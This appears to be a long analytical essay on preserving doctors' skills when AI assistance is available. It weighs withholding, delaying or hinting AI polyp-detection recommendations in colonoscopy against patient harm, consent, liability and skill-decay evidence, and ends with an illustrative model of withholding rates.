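The chess and driving experiments both favour unaided practice on cases that a person could solve with effort. To choose these cases, a hospital has to know something about each one before the doctor decides. With mammograms, the AI can read the image first, and the hospital can then decide whether to show the doctor the result. In a live colonoscopy, however, nobody knows in advance what the camera will show. A hospital could instead sort recorded colonoscopies by how many doctors of similar experience had missed the polyp. Recordings let doctors practise searching the picture but not moving the camera, so doctors would still need some unaided live examinations, chosen without regard to difficulty.

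The stakes should influence which cases are chosen, although none of these studies put anyone at risk, since chess players could only lose a game and drivers could only crash a simulated car. Srivastava and colleagues counted the collisions, and their results show why a hospital can't simply copy a training schedule that works in a simulator. In live work, it makes sense to start by withholding recommendations in cases where a second doctor will check the result or a mistake can be corrected later.

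A schedule meant to preserve doctors' skills has to withhold some recommendations that are probably right. Withholding poor advice does no harm, so a hospital could hide recommendations only when the AI was unsure, provided that its confidence was a good indicator of whether it was right. But doctors would then practise only on the cases that the AI found difficult, some of which might be too difficult for them as well. They would still have help with all the routine cases, which make up most of the work they would have to do alone if the software failed.

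## Is it enough to delay or shorten the recommendation?

However carefully a hospital chooses which patients to treat without the AI's recommendation, each of them misses advice that might have helped. Delaying the recommendation until the doctor has decided, or replacing it with a hint, would be better if it preserved doctors' skill equally well.

### Four arrangements for one polyp

Suppose a doctor is drawing the camera back through a stretch of bowel that contains one small, flat polyp, which the software can recognise. With the software off, the doctor searches alone. With commit-first, the software runs but hides its marks until the doctor has inspected the stretch and recorded any growths. The marks then appear while there is still time to go back. With a pointer, the software prompts the doctor to look at the stretch again but doesn't show where the polyp is. With the full recommendation,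 a box appears around the polyp as soon as it comes into view.

| | What the doctor practises | What the decision gains from the AI | How the doctor learns whether they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shown | Searching, and deciding alone when to move on | Nothing | They don't learn of a missed polyp unless someone reviews the recording |
| Commit-first | Searching, with help to follow | A chance to go back for a missed polyp | They compare their answer with the marks at once |
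| Pointer | Searching a stretch that they know is suspicious | A second look in roughly the right place | Finding the polyp settles it, but finding nothing leaves them unsure |
| Full recommendation | Judging whether the marked spot is a polyp | The polyp's exact location | They can't tell whether they would have found it alone |

Commit-first looks like the best option because the doctor does the whole search and the patient still benefits from the software. This assumes that doctors learn as much from searching when they know help will follow as when they search without it. Experiments on these arrangements have mostly used meals, chess and arithmetic, and some measured only whether people caught the AI's mistakes, not what they could do later without it.

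### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 people who were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, press a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

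When people saw a wrong AI suggestion immediately, they removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time and the right one only 8% of the time. People who had to answer first, ask for the suggestion or wait for it removed the named ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People without AI chose correctly on 49% of the same questions, so the delay recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

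The delay did not improve results overall. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a delay and 56% without one. Since those with a delay did better when the AI was wrong, they presumably did worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts them at about 67% on those questions, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once.

A fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) may help explain this trade-off. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement. Commit-first should help with the lost effort but could worsen the overconfidence. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue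 that people who have already answered remain anchored to that answer when they interpret the AI's output.

The meal experiment only loosely supports commit-first as a way to reduce overreliance, because its main results combine all three kinds of delay. It included no later test without the AI, so it can't show whether any of the delays preserves skill.

### Does answering first teach anything?

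*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) did include such a test. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions with different meals. Participants answered the first question alone, received some form of help or feedback on the second, and answered the third alone.

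The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

c = (third score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 60% to 70% correct has a gain of 0.25, because they have closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If the score falls, the formula divides the drop by the first score instead.

In each of three experiments, people had AI help for some facts. For others, they decided alone and then learned either just whether they were right, or whether they were right and why. The table shows their average gains on the third question.

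| | AI help | Decided alone, then heard right or wrong | Decided alone, then heard right or wrong and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recommendation with an explanation (251 people) | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Commit-first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved the decision at hand. But people learned no more from the full recommendation than from being told whether they were right, and commit-first did no better, although the researchers had expected it to. People who got only an explanation had to work out which meal it supported, and they learned significantly more than from right-or-wrong feedback alone. The effect was small to medium by the usual rule of thumb, and it held up in a replication.

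The second row also comes close to a direct comparison between withholding and commit-first. The same people learned nearly three times as much when they decided alone and then got an explanation as when they answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's advice. They saw the same kind of explanation both times, but with feedback they found out for certain whether they were right, while the AI's advice was only an opinion. They were told that the AI was sometimes wrong, although it never was. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may examine feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional advice, or may accept or reject the AI's answer without thinking about its reasons.

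So commit-first might teach more if the software presented its marks as a correction, provided the marks were reliable enough. The experiment was also very different from medical practice. Participants had no special expertise, and the typical person finished the whole experiment in six minutes. They were learning new facts about food, not maintaining a skill they had used for years.

### What commit-first offers and what it leaves out

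A hospital can use commit-first for every patient, which gives the doctor five times as many searches as withholding the recommendation in 20% of cases. Each search may be worth less as practice when help follows, but a comparison of single cases misses this difference in number. The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues also weakly supports the idea that what matters is how long people work before they ask for help.

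The quantity only helps if doctors take the first search seriously. A doctor who knows the marks will appear in a moment may glance at the bowel wall, record "nothing found" and wait. Gajos and Mamykina saw no sign of this, since first answers under commit-first were about as good as answers without AI. But their participants didn't know which questions the AI would respond to, so they had a reason to try on all of them. A hospital could create the same uncertainty by combining commit-first with withholding, so that the marks sometimes stay hidden even after the doctor has answered.

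Commit-first also takes time, because the doctor has to record an answer and then return to any spot that the marks reveal. In the meal-replacement experiment, people rated the delayed arrangements as more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the delay, yet they trusted and liked the delayed arrangements less than immediate advice. Buçinca and colleagues worry that users will resist such designs and suggest using them only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A hospital that followed this advice would again have to decide how often to make its doctors think first.

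Finally, a doctor who always gets the marks afterwards never has to declare a stretch of bowel clear with nobody checking, as the doctor will have to do when the software fails. Deciding when to stop looking may need separate practice. In the fraction experiments, people who lost their assistant solved fewer problems and skipped more, which suggests that help can weaken the willingness to persist. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who are used to commit-first also give up early.

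### Pointing without giving the answer

A pointer leaves more of the work to the person than a full recommendation does, but it still helps with the decision at hand. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the software showed players the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it only flagged those moments as important (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players had no help.

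Action signals led to the best moves when they appeared, but afterwards players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals helped less with the flagged move, but players did better on the moves that followed. One participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players got less out of them.

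Laziness may not fully explain the later mistakes. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a recommended move is optimal only if the play that follows is too, which people may not manage. A player who follows the engine's move may therefore reach a position too difficult to handle. This problem wouldn't arise in colonoscopy, where marking a polyp doesn't make the next stretch of bowel harder to search. Poulidis and colleagues measured play only within the games, so their results show how a signal affects the next few moves, but not what players could do weeks later without it.

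Whether a signal gives away the answer depends on which skill the hospital wants to preserve. A box around a polyp gives away the answer for detection, but for diagnosis it only directs attention, because the doctor must still judge what the growth is. A vaguer message that names only the stretch of bowel would leave some searching to do, but the doctor would still get no practice at noticing that something is wrong without an alert. The doctor might also relax whenever no message came. The 12-week chess experiment can't show how serious this problem is, because every player in it received alerts at important moments.

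Pointers and hints seem better suited to tasks where the hard part is working out an answer. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that in the school experiment with AI tutors, students who had the guided version scored about the same on the unaided exam as students who had practised without AI, but believed they had done better.

### Telling people how much they hand over

Another option is to leave the help fully available and make people aware of how they use it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 people in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. During practice, most could use an AI assistant that gave only guidance by default but would give the complete answer on request. After each problem, some people also read a short note about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice,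 and what to watch for next time.

People who got these notes had about half the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and higher odds of solving each test problem (odds ratio 1.51, confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The notes seem to have worked mainly by breaking a habit. After asking for one complete answer, people without notes asked for the next one 70% of the time, while people with notes did so 56% of the time.

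Both effects are uncertain. Maier and colleagues had specified the expected direction in advance and used one-sided tests, which count both results as significant. The more common two-sided tests would have put both narrowly on the other side of the line. The benefit also looks small beside the result for people who practised without AI:

| | Average score on the unaided test |
|---|---|
| No AI during practice | 65% |
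| Assistant only | 62% |
| Assistant and notes | 67% |
| Assistant and points for using it less | 58% |
| Assistant, notes and points | 64% |

There was little harm to undo, since the gap between 62% and 65% could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of people who had only the assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, whereas in the similar experiment by Liu and colleagues, most people with the assistant said they mainly asked for answers. Having to ask explicitly may have put people off. Everyone also saw the correct solution after each practice problem, so even those who copied an answer could learn from it.

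The points reduced people's use of the assistant but didn't improve their test scores. A hospital that only rewarded doctors for switching the software off might therefore find that they used it less without learning more.

The test came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether notes like these would still work after months. The chess players overused their help button even though they knew the risk, but nobody reminded them after each move. Liu and colleagues doubt that surface-level changes to AI systems can protect people's long-term ability. But notes are easy to add and don't take help away. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that refusing to give answers can demotivate weaker learners, and that people sometimes get around such restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available. A programmer can easily do this by opening another chatbot, but a doctor can't do so in the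 middle of a colonoscopy.

### A withheld case needs an answer afterwards

The nutrition results also show why withholding the recommendation may not be enough. People who decided alone learned much more when they heard the reason for the right answer. Hearing only that they were wrong taught them little, even though they could infer the right answer because there were only two meals to choose from. The next question on the same fact showed different meals, so remembering the earlier answer didn't help them unless they knew the reason for it.

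A doctor who misses a polyp in an unaided examination usually doesn't find out. If the doctor tends to pass too quickly over the far side of each fold of the colon, an examination that seemed to go well gives them more practice at the same poor search and another apparent reason to trust it.

Doctors get laboratory results only for the growths they remove. These results show when a doctor has removed a harmless growth, but not when a doctor has missed one that should have been removed. Unaided practice could therefore teach doctors to avoid false alarms without correcting their misses.

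If a hospital reviews unaided examinations with the software afterwards, it should send the doctor the missed polyps automatically, because the online chess players Riedl and Bogert studied mostly sought feedback after successes, when it didn't help them. Each polyp should come with the reason it was easy to miss, such as a slight change of colour or a position behind a fold. The software overlooks some polyps and mistakes other things for them, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the doctor was right, and the doctor and a colleague would also have to check its marks.

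The review benefits the patient as well as the doctor if the doctor sees the AI's marks before the examination ends, and the arrangement is then commit-first. If the doctor sees them that evening, the decision is unaided, but the hospital may have to call the patient back for a second colonoscopy.

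## What does withholding cost, and who bears it?

When a hospital switches its polyp software off for some patients, the doctor will miss growths that the software would have pointed out. The immediate loss is simple to calculate:

immediate loss = withholding rate × (assisted performance − unaided performance)

Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) report a Danish colonoscopy trial in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*. Four centres examined 795 patients, alternating two weeks with the AI software on and two weeks with it off. Doctors and nurses found an adenoma in 59.1% of patients with the software and 46.6% without it, a gap of 12.5 points. If a hospital with the same gap withheld the software in 20% of examinations, its overall detection rate would fall by 0.20 × 12.5 = 2.5 points, from 59.1% to 56.6%. For every 1,000 patients, 25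 fewer would have an adenoma found.

All 25 would be among the 200 patients who had no software. Those 200 would have a chance of having an adenoma found that was 12.5 percentage points lower, while the other 800 would lose nothing.

A rough calculation gives the gap a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 19 points, which corresponds to a loss of between 11 and 39 patients per 1,000. Also, 22% of the patients examined with the software had come for a check-up after an earlier polyp removal, compared with 14% of the others. Such patients tend to have more polyps, so this difference could explain about 2 of the 12.5 points, based on detection rates in the Norwegian trial.

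The gap between assisted and unaided performance can also widen over time. Better software would raise assisted performance. If a future version found adenomas in 70% of these patients, withholding it from 20% of them would lower the overall detection rate by 4.7 points instead of 2.5. Deskilling would also widen the gap, by lowering unaided performance. A hospital that waits until its doctors have lost skill will therefore miss more adenomas per practice case than one that starts early.

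### Where the software helps little

Patients lose little from withholding where the software makes little difference, as it did for the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial. Two randomised trials with experienced doctors also found little benefit: *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, with 914 patients in Germany, and *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, with 497 patients in Europe and Canada. But the average benefit across trials is larger. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy position statement by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, reports a gap of 8 points from a review of 44 randomised trials.

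Trainees may not need the software more than other endoscopists do. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials and found that the software raised the detection rate by 6.9 percentage points, no more than the average for all trials. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference at an Austrian hospital, where trainees' detection rate was 21.5% without the software and 42.9% with it, while experts' rates were 33.3% and 39.8%. However, the examinations without the software dated from earlier years, and the trainees had done only about 50 with it.

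| | Without software | With software | Fewer patients with a growth found, per 1,000, at a 20% withholding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish trial | 46.6% | 59.1% | 25 |
| Review of 44 trials | 36.7% | 44.7% | 16 |
| Five trials with less experienced doctors | – | 6.9 points higher | 14 |
| Austrian trainees | 21.5% | 42.9% | 43 |
| German private practices | 32.9% | 34.5% | 3 |
| European and Canadian hospitals | 37.7% | 38.4% | 1 |
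| Experienced Norwegian doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | None |

Experience alone doesn't explain these differences, because the experts in the Danish trial gained 12.6 points from the software. A hospital therefore can't assume that withholding the software from senior doctors will do little harm, and has to measure how much its own staff gain from it.

### How much a missed adenoma matters

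Most of the extra adenomas people find with the software are tiny. In the Danish trial, they found 413 adenomas of 5 millimetres or less with it and 323 without it, but almost the same number of large ones (63 and 61). Altal and colleagues found no difference in advanced adenomas, though they rate that evidence as very uncertain. Most of the 25 patients per 1,000 would therefore have a small growth that may never harm them.

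A model reported by Bretthauer and colleagues predicts 82 bowel cancers per 10,000 patients in the ten years after a colonoscopy without the software, and 71 with it. Withholding it from 20% of patients would mean about two more cancers per 10,000. But the uncertainty range includes no benefit, and the model relies on the general link between detection rates and cancer, which may not hold when most of the extra polyps found are tiny. Lagström and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors must remove 2,352 polyps of 5 millimetres or less to prevent one cancer over ten years. Applying that estimate to the small polyps in their trial gives about 0.3 more cancers per 10,000 patients. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

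Patients examined without the software also avoid some burdens. Doctors who use it remove more harmless growths, and the model predicts 635 more patients per 10,000 will need follow-up colonoscopies. A 20% withholding rate would spare about 127 of those patients the follow-up. Experts disagree about whether the benefits are worth these burdens. The European panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation to use the software in screening and follow-up colonoscopies. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way and says clinicians should not feel obliged to use it.

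Withholding polyp software may therefore do almost no harm to patients' health. Withholding an AI that detects existing cancers or warns pilots of collisions would do far more harm, even if the gap in detection were the same, because each miss is dangerous.

### Asking one patient to pay for another

A patient examined without AI bears a risk mainly for the benefit of people the doctor will examine later, when the AI has failed or isn't available. Choosing these patients at random makes this fairer, because every patient has the same chance of an unaided examination and can benefit from a hospital whose doctors can cope without AI. But many patients won't receive that benefit because they will never return.

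The burden is also unequal if trainees do most of the unaided examinations. In the Danish trial, experts with the software found an adenoma in 59.9% of patients, compared with 43.9% for less experienced staff without it. The disadvantage for a patient examined by an inexperienced doctor without the software could be much larger than the average gap. If a hospital's private patients always see a senior doctor, its other patients will bear most of the burden.

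Consent is a harder problem. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that under English law, doctors must tell patients about the risks, benefits and alternatives of a treatment they propose, including any risk that a reasonable person would consider significant. The European panel believes that most well-informed patients would want the software on. If so, many would presumably want to know that the hospital planned to switch it off. But the six panel members who voted against the recommendation backed a statement that most such patients would not want it, so the case for telling patients is weaker for polyp software than it would be for an AI with proven benefits.

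The Danish centres asked patients to consent only to the colonoscopy, on the grounds that they were testing a product already on the market as part of standard care. Withholding the software for training is harder to defend on those grounds. Patients in the trial who went without it got the centres' usual care, whereas a hospital that normally uses it would be giving some patients less than its usual care for someone else's benefit.

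The hospital could ask patients whether they would accept a possible unaided examination. If 60% agreed, it would have to switch the software off for one in three of them to reach 20% of all patients. Those who agreed might also be healthier or less worried than the rest, which would make the unaided practice less typical of normal work.

Hospitals already ask patients to accept something similar in order to train doctors. A trainee's patient might do better with a senior doctor, but if nobody let trainees practise, there would eventually be no senior doctors. Today's patients also benefit from the risks that earlier patients took. This is a good argument against the view that a patient must always get the best care available.

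But trainees have supervisors. In a Hong Kong trial that Altal and colleagues include, a supervisor was in the room or next door while the trainee worked. When an airline pilot flies by hand for practice, there is also a second pilot on board. An experienced doctor who works without the software may have nobody checking the screen. The comparison with training therefore supports unaided practice more strongly when there is a backup. The comparison is also no defence in an English court because, as Berz explains, the law applies the same objective standard of care whatever the individual doctor's experience.

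### Could a patient sue?

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm involving AI. The statement says professionals can be negligent for failing to use AI as well as for using it badly. One of its examples is a radiologist who does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost, according to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*.

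An English court would ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supported the doctor's decision, and whether that opinion stood up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects this test to remain central. A hospital could cite the AGA's position that nobody is obliged to use polyp software. It could also cite *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a European Society for Organ Transplantation position paper that recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. But that recommendation may not extend to practice on live patients.

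Berz argues that doctors have no duty to use AI, even if it gives better results on average, unless their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information about it to make an informed judgement. That argument offers little protection to a hospital with a withholding schedule, because the hospital has already installed the software and uses it for most patients. The standard of care also changes as tools become common, so a schedule that is defensible now may become less so.

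The hospital itself could be liable. Clyde & Co notes that National Health Service hospital trusts owe patients a duty of care that they can't delegate. The patient would still have to prove that withholding the AI probably caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct what the AI would have shown. A hospital that records unaided examinations and later runs the software on them to teach the doctor would create that evidence. Deleting the recordings might not help the hospital. Berz argues that courts may draw unfavourable conclusions when a party fails to preserve information under its control.

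It is hard to predict how jurors or medical experts would judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the AI's advice was withheld. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, American adults rated the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor had followed the advice and 4.74 if the doctor had rejected it. German doctors gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. A doctor who never saw any advice might seem easier to forgive, having ignored no warning. But a doctor who rejects advice can say that it was wrong for that patient, whereas the reason for withholding it has nothing to do with the patient.

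### Adding a backup

A hospital can reduce the loss without reducing the withholding rate if something else catches the doctor's misses:

immediate loss = withholding rate × gap × (1 − share of the gap that the backup recovers)

If a backup recovered four-fifths of the gap, the Danish figure would fall from 25 patients per 1,000 to 5.

One possible backup is a second examiner. In a Japanese trial that Altal and colleagues include, trainees who had done at most 20 colonoscopies examined 118 patients without the software, and an expert then examined the same patients again. This lets the trainee complete a search unaided and protects the patient, but it makes the procedure longer for the patient and takes up an expert's time. Withdrawing the camera takes about ten minutes, so repeating it for 200 patients would take an expert about 33 hours. A trainee's supervisor may already be in the room,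 so a second examination adds less staff time for trainees than for senior doctors.

The software could be the backup, running unseen and alerting the doctor only after a miss, for example when a polyp had been in view and the doctor had moved on. Unlike commit-first, this wouldn't require the doctor to record an answer for every stretch of bowel. But staff in the Danish trial deliberately left some small, harmless polyps in place, and software that couldn't distinguish these from missed polyps would keep interrupting them. The software would also miss any polyp that never appeared on the screen.

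As with commit-first, a doctor who knows that help will follow may search less carefully. The hospital could leave the backup off in a few examinations, but those patients would again bear the full risk. The backup works only if there is time to correct the mistake. A doctor can go back for a missed polyp, but a pilot who has missed a warning may not have time to respond.

### Choosing safer cases

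The hospital could instead withhold the software where a miss is less likely. In the Danish trial, the gap was 16.3 points among patients who had come for a colonoscopy after a positive screening test. Among everyone else, it works out to about 10 points. If the hospital still withheld the software from 20% of all patients but chose them only from the second group, it would lose about 2 points instead of 2.5.

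The saving is modest, and doctors would get less practice at recognising adenomas. With the software, staff found an adenoma in 74% of the screening patients but in only about half of the others. An examination with nothing to find still gives the doctor practice at searching, but not at recognising easily missed growths.

A hospital can include as many difficult polyps as it likes in a set of stored cases, but too many could make the set unrealistic. In the Danish trial, staff found no adenoma in more than half of the unaided examinations. If nearly every recording contains one, doctors will expect to find something and may search harder than they do in an ordinary clinic. They also know that no patient depends on the result. A realistic set would need many recordings with nothing to find, and doctors would have to watch them to the end.

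A simulator lets trainees practise handling the camera, which recordings do not. It also lets the hospital rehearse events it could not responsibly stage with a patient, such as the software failing halfway through a difficult examination. It can't reproduce the variety of real patients or, as Bainbridge warned, faults that nobody has foreseen. Simulators and recordings are therefore most useful for rare or dangerous situations. A hospital that relied on them for all practice would be assuming that the skills carry over to live work.

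### Time and acceptance

Live practice takes no extra time, at least in colonoscopy. Examinations in the Danish trial averaged about 30 minutes with or without the software. For a doctor who does 500 colonoscopies a year, withholding the software in 20% of them means 100 unaided examinations during normal working hours. Watching 100 ten-minute recordings instead would take about 17 extra hours, so using stored cases shifts the burden from patients to the hospital.

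Withholding AI can add much more time when the AI does the task than when it checks a person's work. In the flight-planning experiment, students working by hand took more than twice as long as those using a tablet. In a job like that, a withholding schedule needs extra staff or fewer cases per shift. Otherwise, people will rush the unaided work and practise doing it badly.

Doctors may also object to a withholding schedule because it could lower their measured performance. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy expects doctors to find adenomas in at least 35% of screening colonoscopies. Suppose a doctor finds them in 36% of patients with the software and 28% without it. If the hospital withheld the software in 20% of procedures, the doctor's overall rate would be 34.4%. Few doctors would accept falling below the standard only because the hospital had switched the software off,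 so the hospital would have to report aided and unaided results separately.

Doctors may also fear being blamed for missing a cancer that the software would have caught. The hospital can state in a written policy that it chose the schedule and takes responsibility for it. If each doctor has to decide when to work without the software, the most cautious may never do it, even if they need the practice.

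## How often should a recommendation be withheld?

No study seems to have established a best withholding rate for polyp software or any other AI system. The 20% in the hospital example is only a round number. Until a trial compares several rates, a hospital can look at the rules other professions follow and how fast unused skills fade, and use a model to combine those facts with the drawbacks of practice.

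### Rules that name a number and rules that don't

Aviation comes closest to a fixed frequency. In the United States and Europe, airline pilots generally need three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days before they may carry passengers, and they can do these in an approved simulator. The rule sets a number of landings rather than a share, so three landings are 5% of the total for a pilot who lands 60 times in 90 days and half the total for one who lands six times. The rule also doesn't specify how much of the rest of a flight pilots must fly by hand. The US aviation regulator issued safety alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017, but such alerts are only advisory.

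A target number of unaided cases may suit hospitals better than a percentage. At a 20% withholding rate, a doctor who does 50 colonoscopies a year gets ten unaided ones, or fewer than one a month. If skills fade over time, that doctor needs a higher rate than a busier colleague to keep the same level of skill.

Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) wrote in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks* that regulators still needed more research before they could set science-based standards for keeping up pilots' manual flying skills.

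In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which does not specify how often AI should be withheld. They recommend that hospitals monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after the introduction of AI. They add that a "washout period" without the software might also be needed, to observe how it has affected doctors' abilities rather than to give them practice. The society found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence, so its six recommendations are based on expert opinion. It made no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after they have learned the basics.

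Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, a letter replying to the curriculum, would rather teach trainees how to work with AI than withhold it from them. They compare AI to the scope guide, a display that helps doctors steer the endoscope. In their view, trainees learn to combine the display with what they see and feel, and can adapt when it is missing. The comparison is encouraging, but they offer no data to show that the same is true of detection software.

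The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions, includes the item "Periodically test operator decision-making without ADM support" but gives no interval. The checklist mentions 10% only as an example of the share of past decisions that auditors might review, not as a rate for unaided work. It is a self-assessment aid, not a test of legal compliance.

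Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, doesn't set a frequency either. It requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency suggests a "forced error mode" for this purpose (AESIA, 2025). Like the planted errors discussed earlier, forced errors don't test unaided skill.

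### How fast unused skills fade

The faster a skill fades, the more often people presumably need to practise it. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues reviewed the research on forgetting in a 1998 meta-analysis, *Factors that influence skill decay and retention*. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, cites meta-analytic findings that practised movements, such as those used in flying, fade slowly, while weakly learned knowledge, such as material for an exam, fades fast.

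Research on forgetting usually follows people who have stopped practising altogether, so the rates it reports may be too high for skills that doctors still use with the software on, such as steering the camera. The rates could be too low for other skills if doctors pick up bad habits from using the software, as the Polish researchers suspect.

Wijlens and colleagues tried to find the best interval between practice sessions directly. At Delft University of Technology, they taught 38 beginners to control an aircraft's pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tilt to either side) in a simulator. Everyone completed 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. One group then returned after six months, another after three and six months, and the third after two, four and six months.

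On their first return, all three groups performed clearly worse than at the end of training. The average error had grown by 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 degrees in roll, or roughly 15% and 33%. But the groups did not differ significantly, even though one had been away for two months and another for six. The results suggest that people lose skill quickly at first and that the loss then levels off, whereas the researchers had expected people to keep their skill at first and then lose it at an increasing rate. If the loss does come early, a hospital that wants to prevent it altogether would need practice sessions much less than two months apart. A hospital that accepts the loss might gain little from choosing two months over six.

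The return visits also served as short refreshers. After two months away, five runs (seven and a half minutes) brought people back to a level not significantly worse than at the end of training. After three months away, five runs weren't enough. Short, frequent refreshers may therefore work better than rare ones. At six months, however, people who had no refresher did about as well as those who had two, and those who had one did worst. None of these differences was statistically significant, and each group had only 12 or 13 people. Wijlens and colleagues therefore could not identify a best interval and called for an experiment with at least twice as many people per group and gaps from a few hours to several years.

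Forgetting also varies greatly from one task to another. *The enrichment paradox* estimates forgetting rates for four fields, ranging from 0.002 to 0.047, a difference of about 25 times. The comparison is loose, partly because some rates are per session and others per month. Each rate also comes from a single observation. The value of 0.047, for example, reproduces the 17% drop in exam scores in the school experiment with an AI tutor, but a curve with one adjustable number can be made to fit a single point.

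### A simple model

The following model illustrates which facts a hospital would need to choose a withholding rate. Its numbers are invented, so a hospital can't base its rate on the results.

Let w be the withholding rate and s a person's skill. A skill of 0 means what someone keeps without any unaided practice, and a skill of 1 means the best that constant practice can achieve. Each unaided case closes a fraction of the gap between s and 1, and each aided case erases a fraction of s. Skill settles where the gains and losses are equal:

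learning speed × w × (1 − s) = forgetting speed × (1 − w) × s

If r is the speed of learning divided by the speed of forgetting, solving for s gives

s = rw / (rw + 1 − w)

Suppose r is 5, so that people learn five times as fast as they forget. At a withholding rate of 20%, s is 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56. Withholding the recommendation in a fifth of cases therefore produces more than half of the attainable skill, and withholding it in the other four-fifths as well would add the rest.

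Unaided accuracy, U, rises with skill from U0 (no practice) to U1 (constant practice):

U = U0 + (U1 − U0)s

Suppose people working unaided are right in 60% of cases without practice and 80% with constant practice, and their assisted accuracy, A, is 90%. If recommendations are withheld in 20% of cases, unaided accuracy is 71%.

The hospital wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = w(A − U) + K(1 − U)

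The first term is the immediate harm from withholding. The second is the harm from errors when people have to work without the AI because it has failed or isn't available. K is the number of these cases per ordinary case, multiplied by how many times as much harm an error does in them. If the AI fails once for every 100 ordinary cases and an error during a failure does 50 times as much harm, K is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

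With these numbers, the best withholding rate is zero for any K up to 0.3. It rises to about 31% at K = 0.5 and about 72% at K = 1. From K = 1.5 upwards it is 100%, meaning errors during failures are so harmful that people should not use the AI at all.

### When withholding starts to pay

To see where the threshold of 0.3 comes from, start with no withholding and consider a very small rate, w. It costs w(A − U0), because people who have had no practice make those decisions. At such a small rate, skill is close to rw, so unaided accuracy rises by about rw(U1 − U0). That improvement is worth K times as much during failures. Withholding therefore pays if

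K × r × (U1 − U0) > A − U0

In the example, the left side is K × 5 × 0.2, or simply K, and the right side is 0.3.

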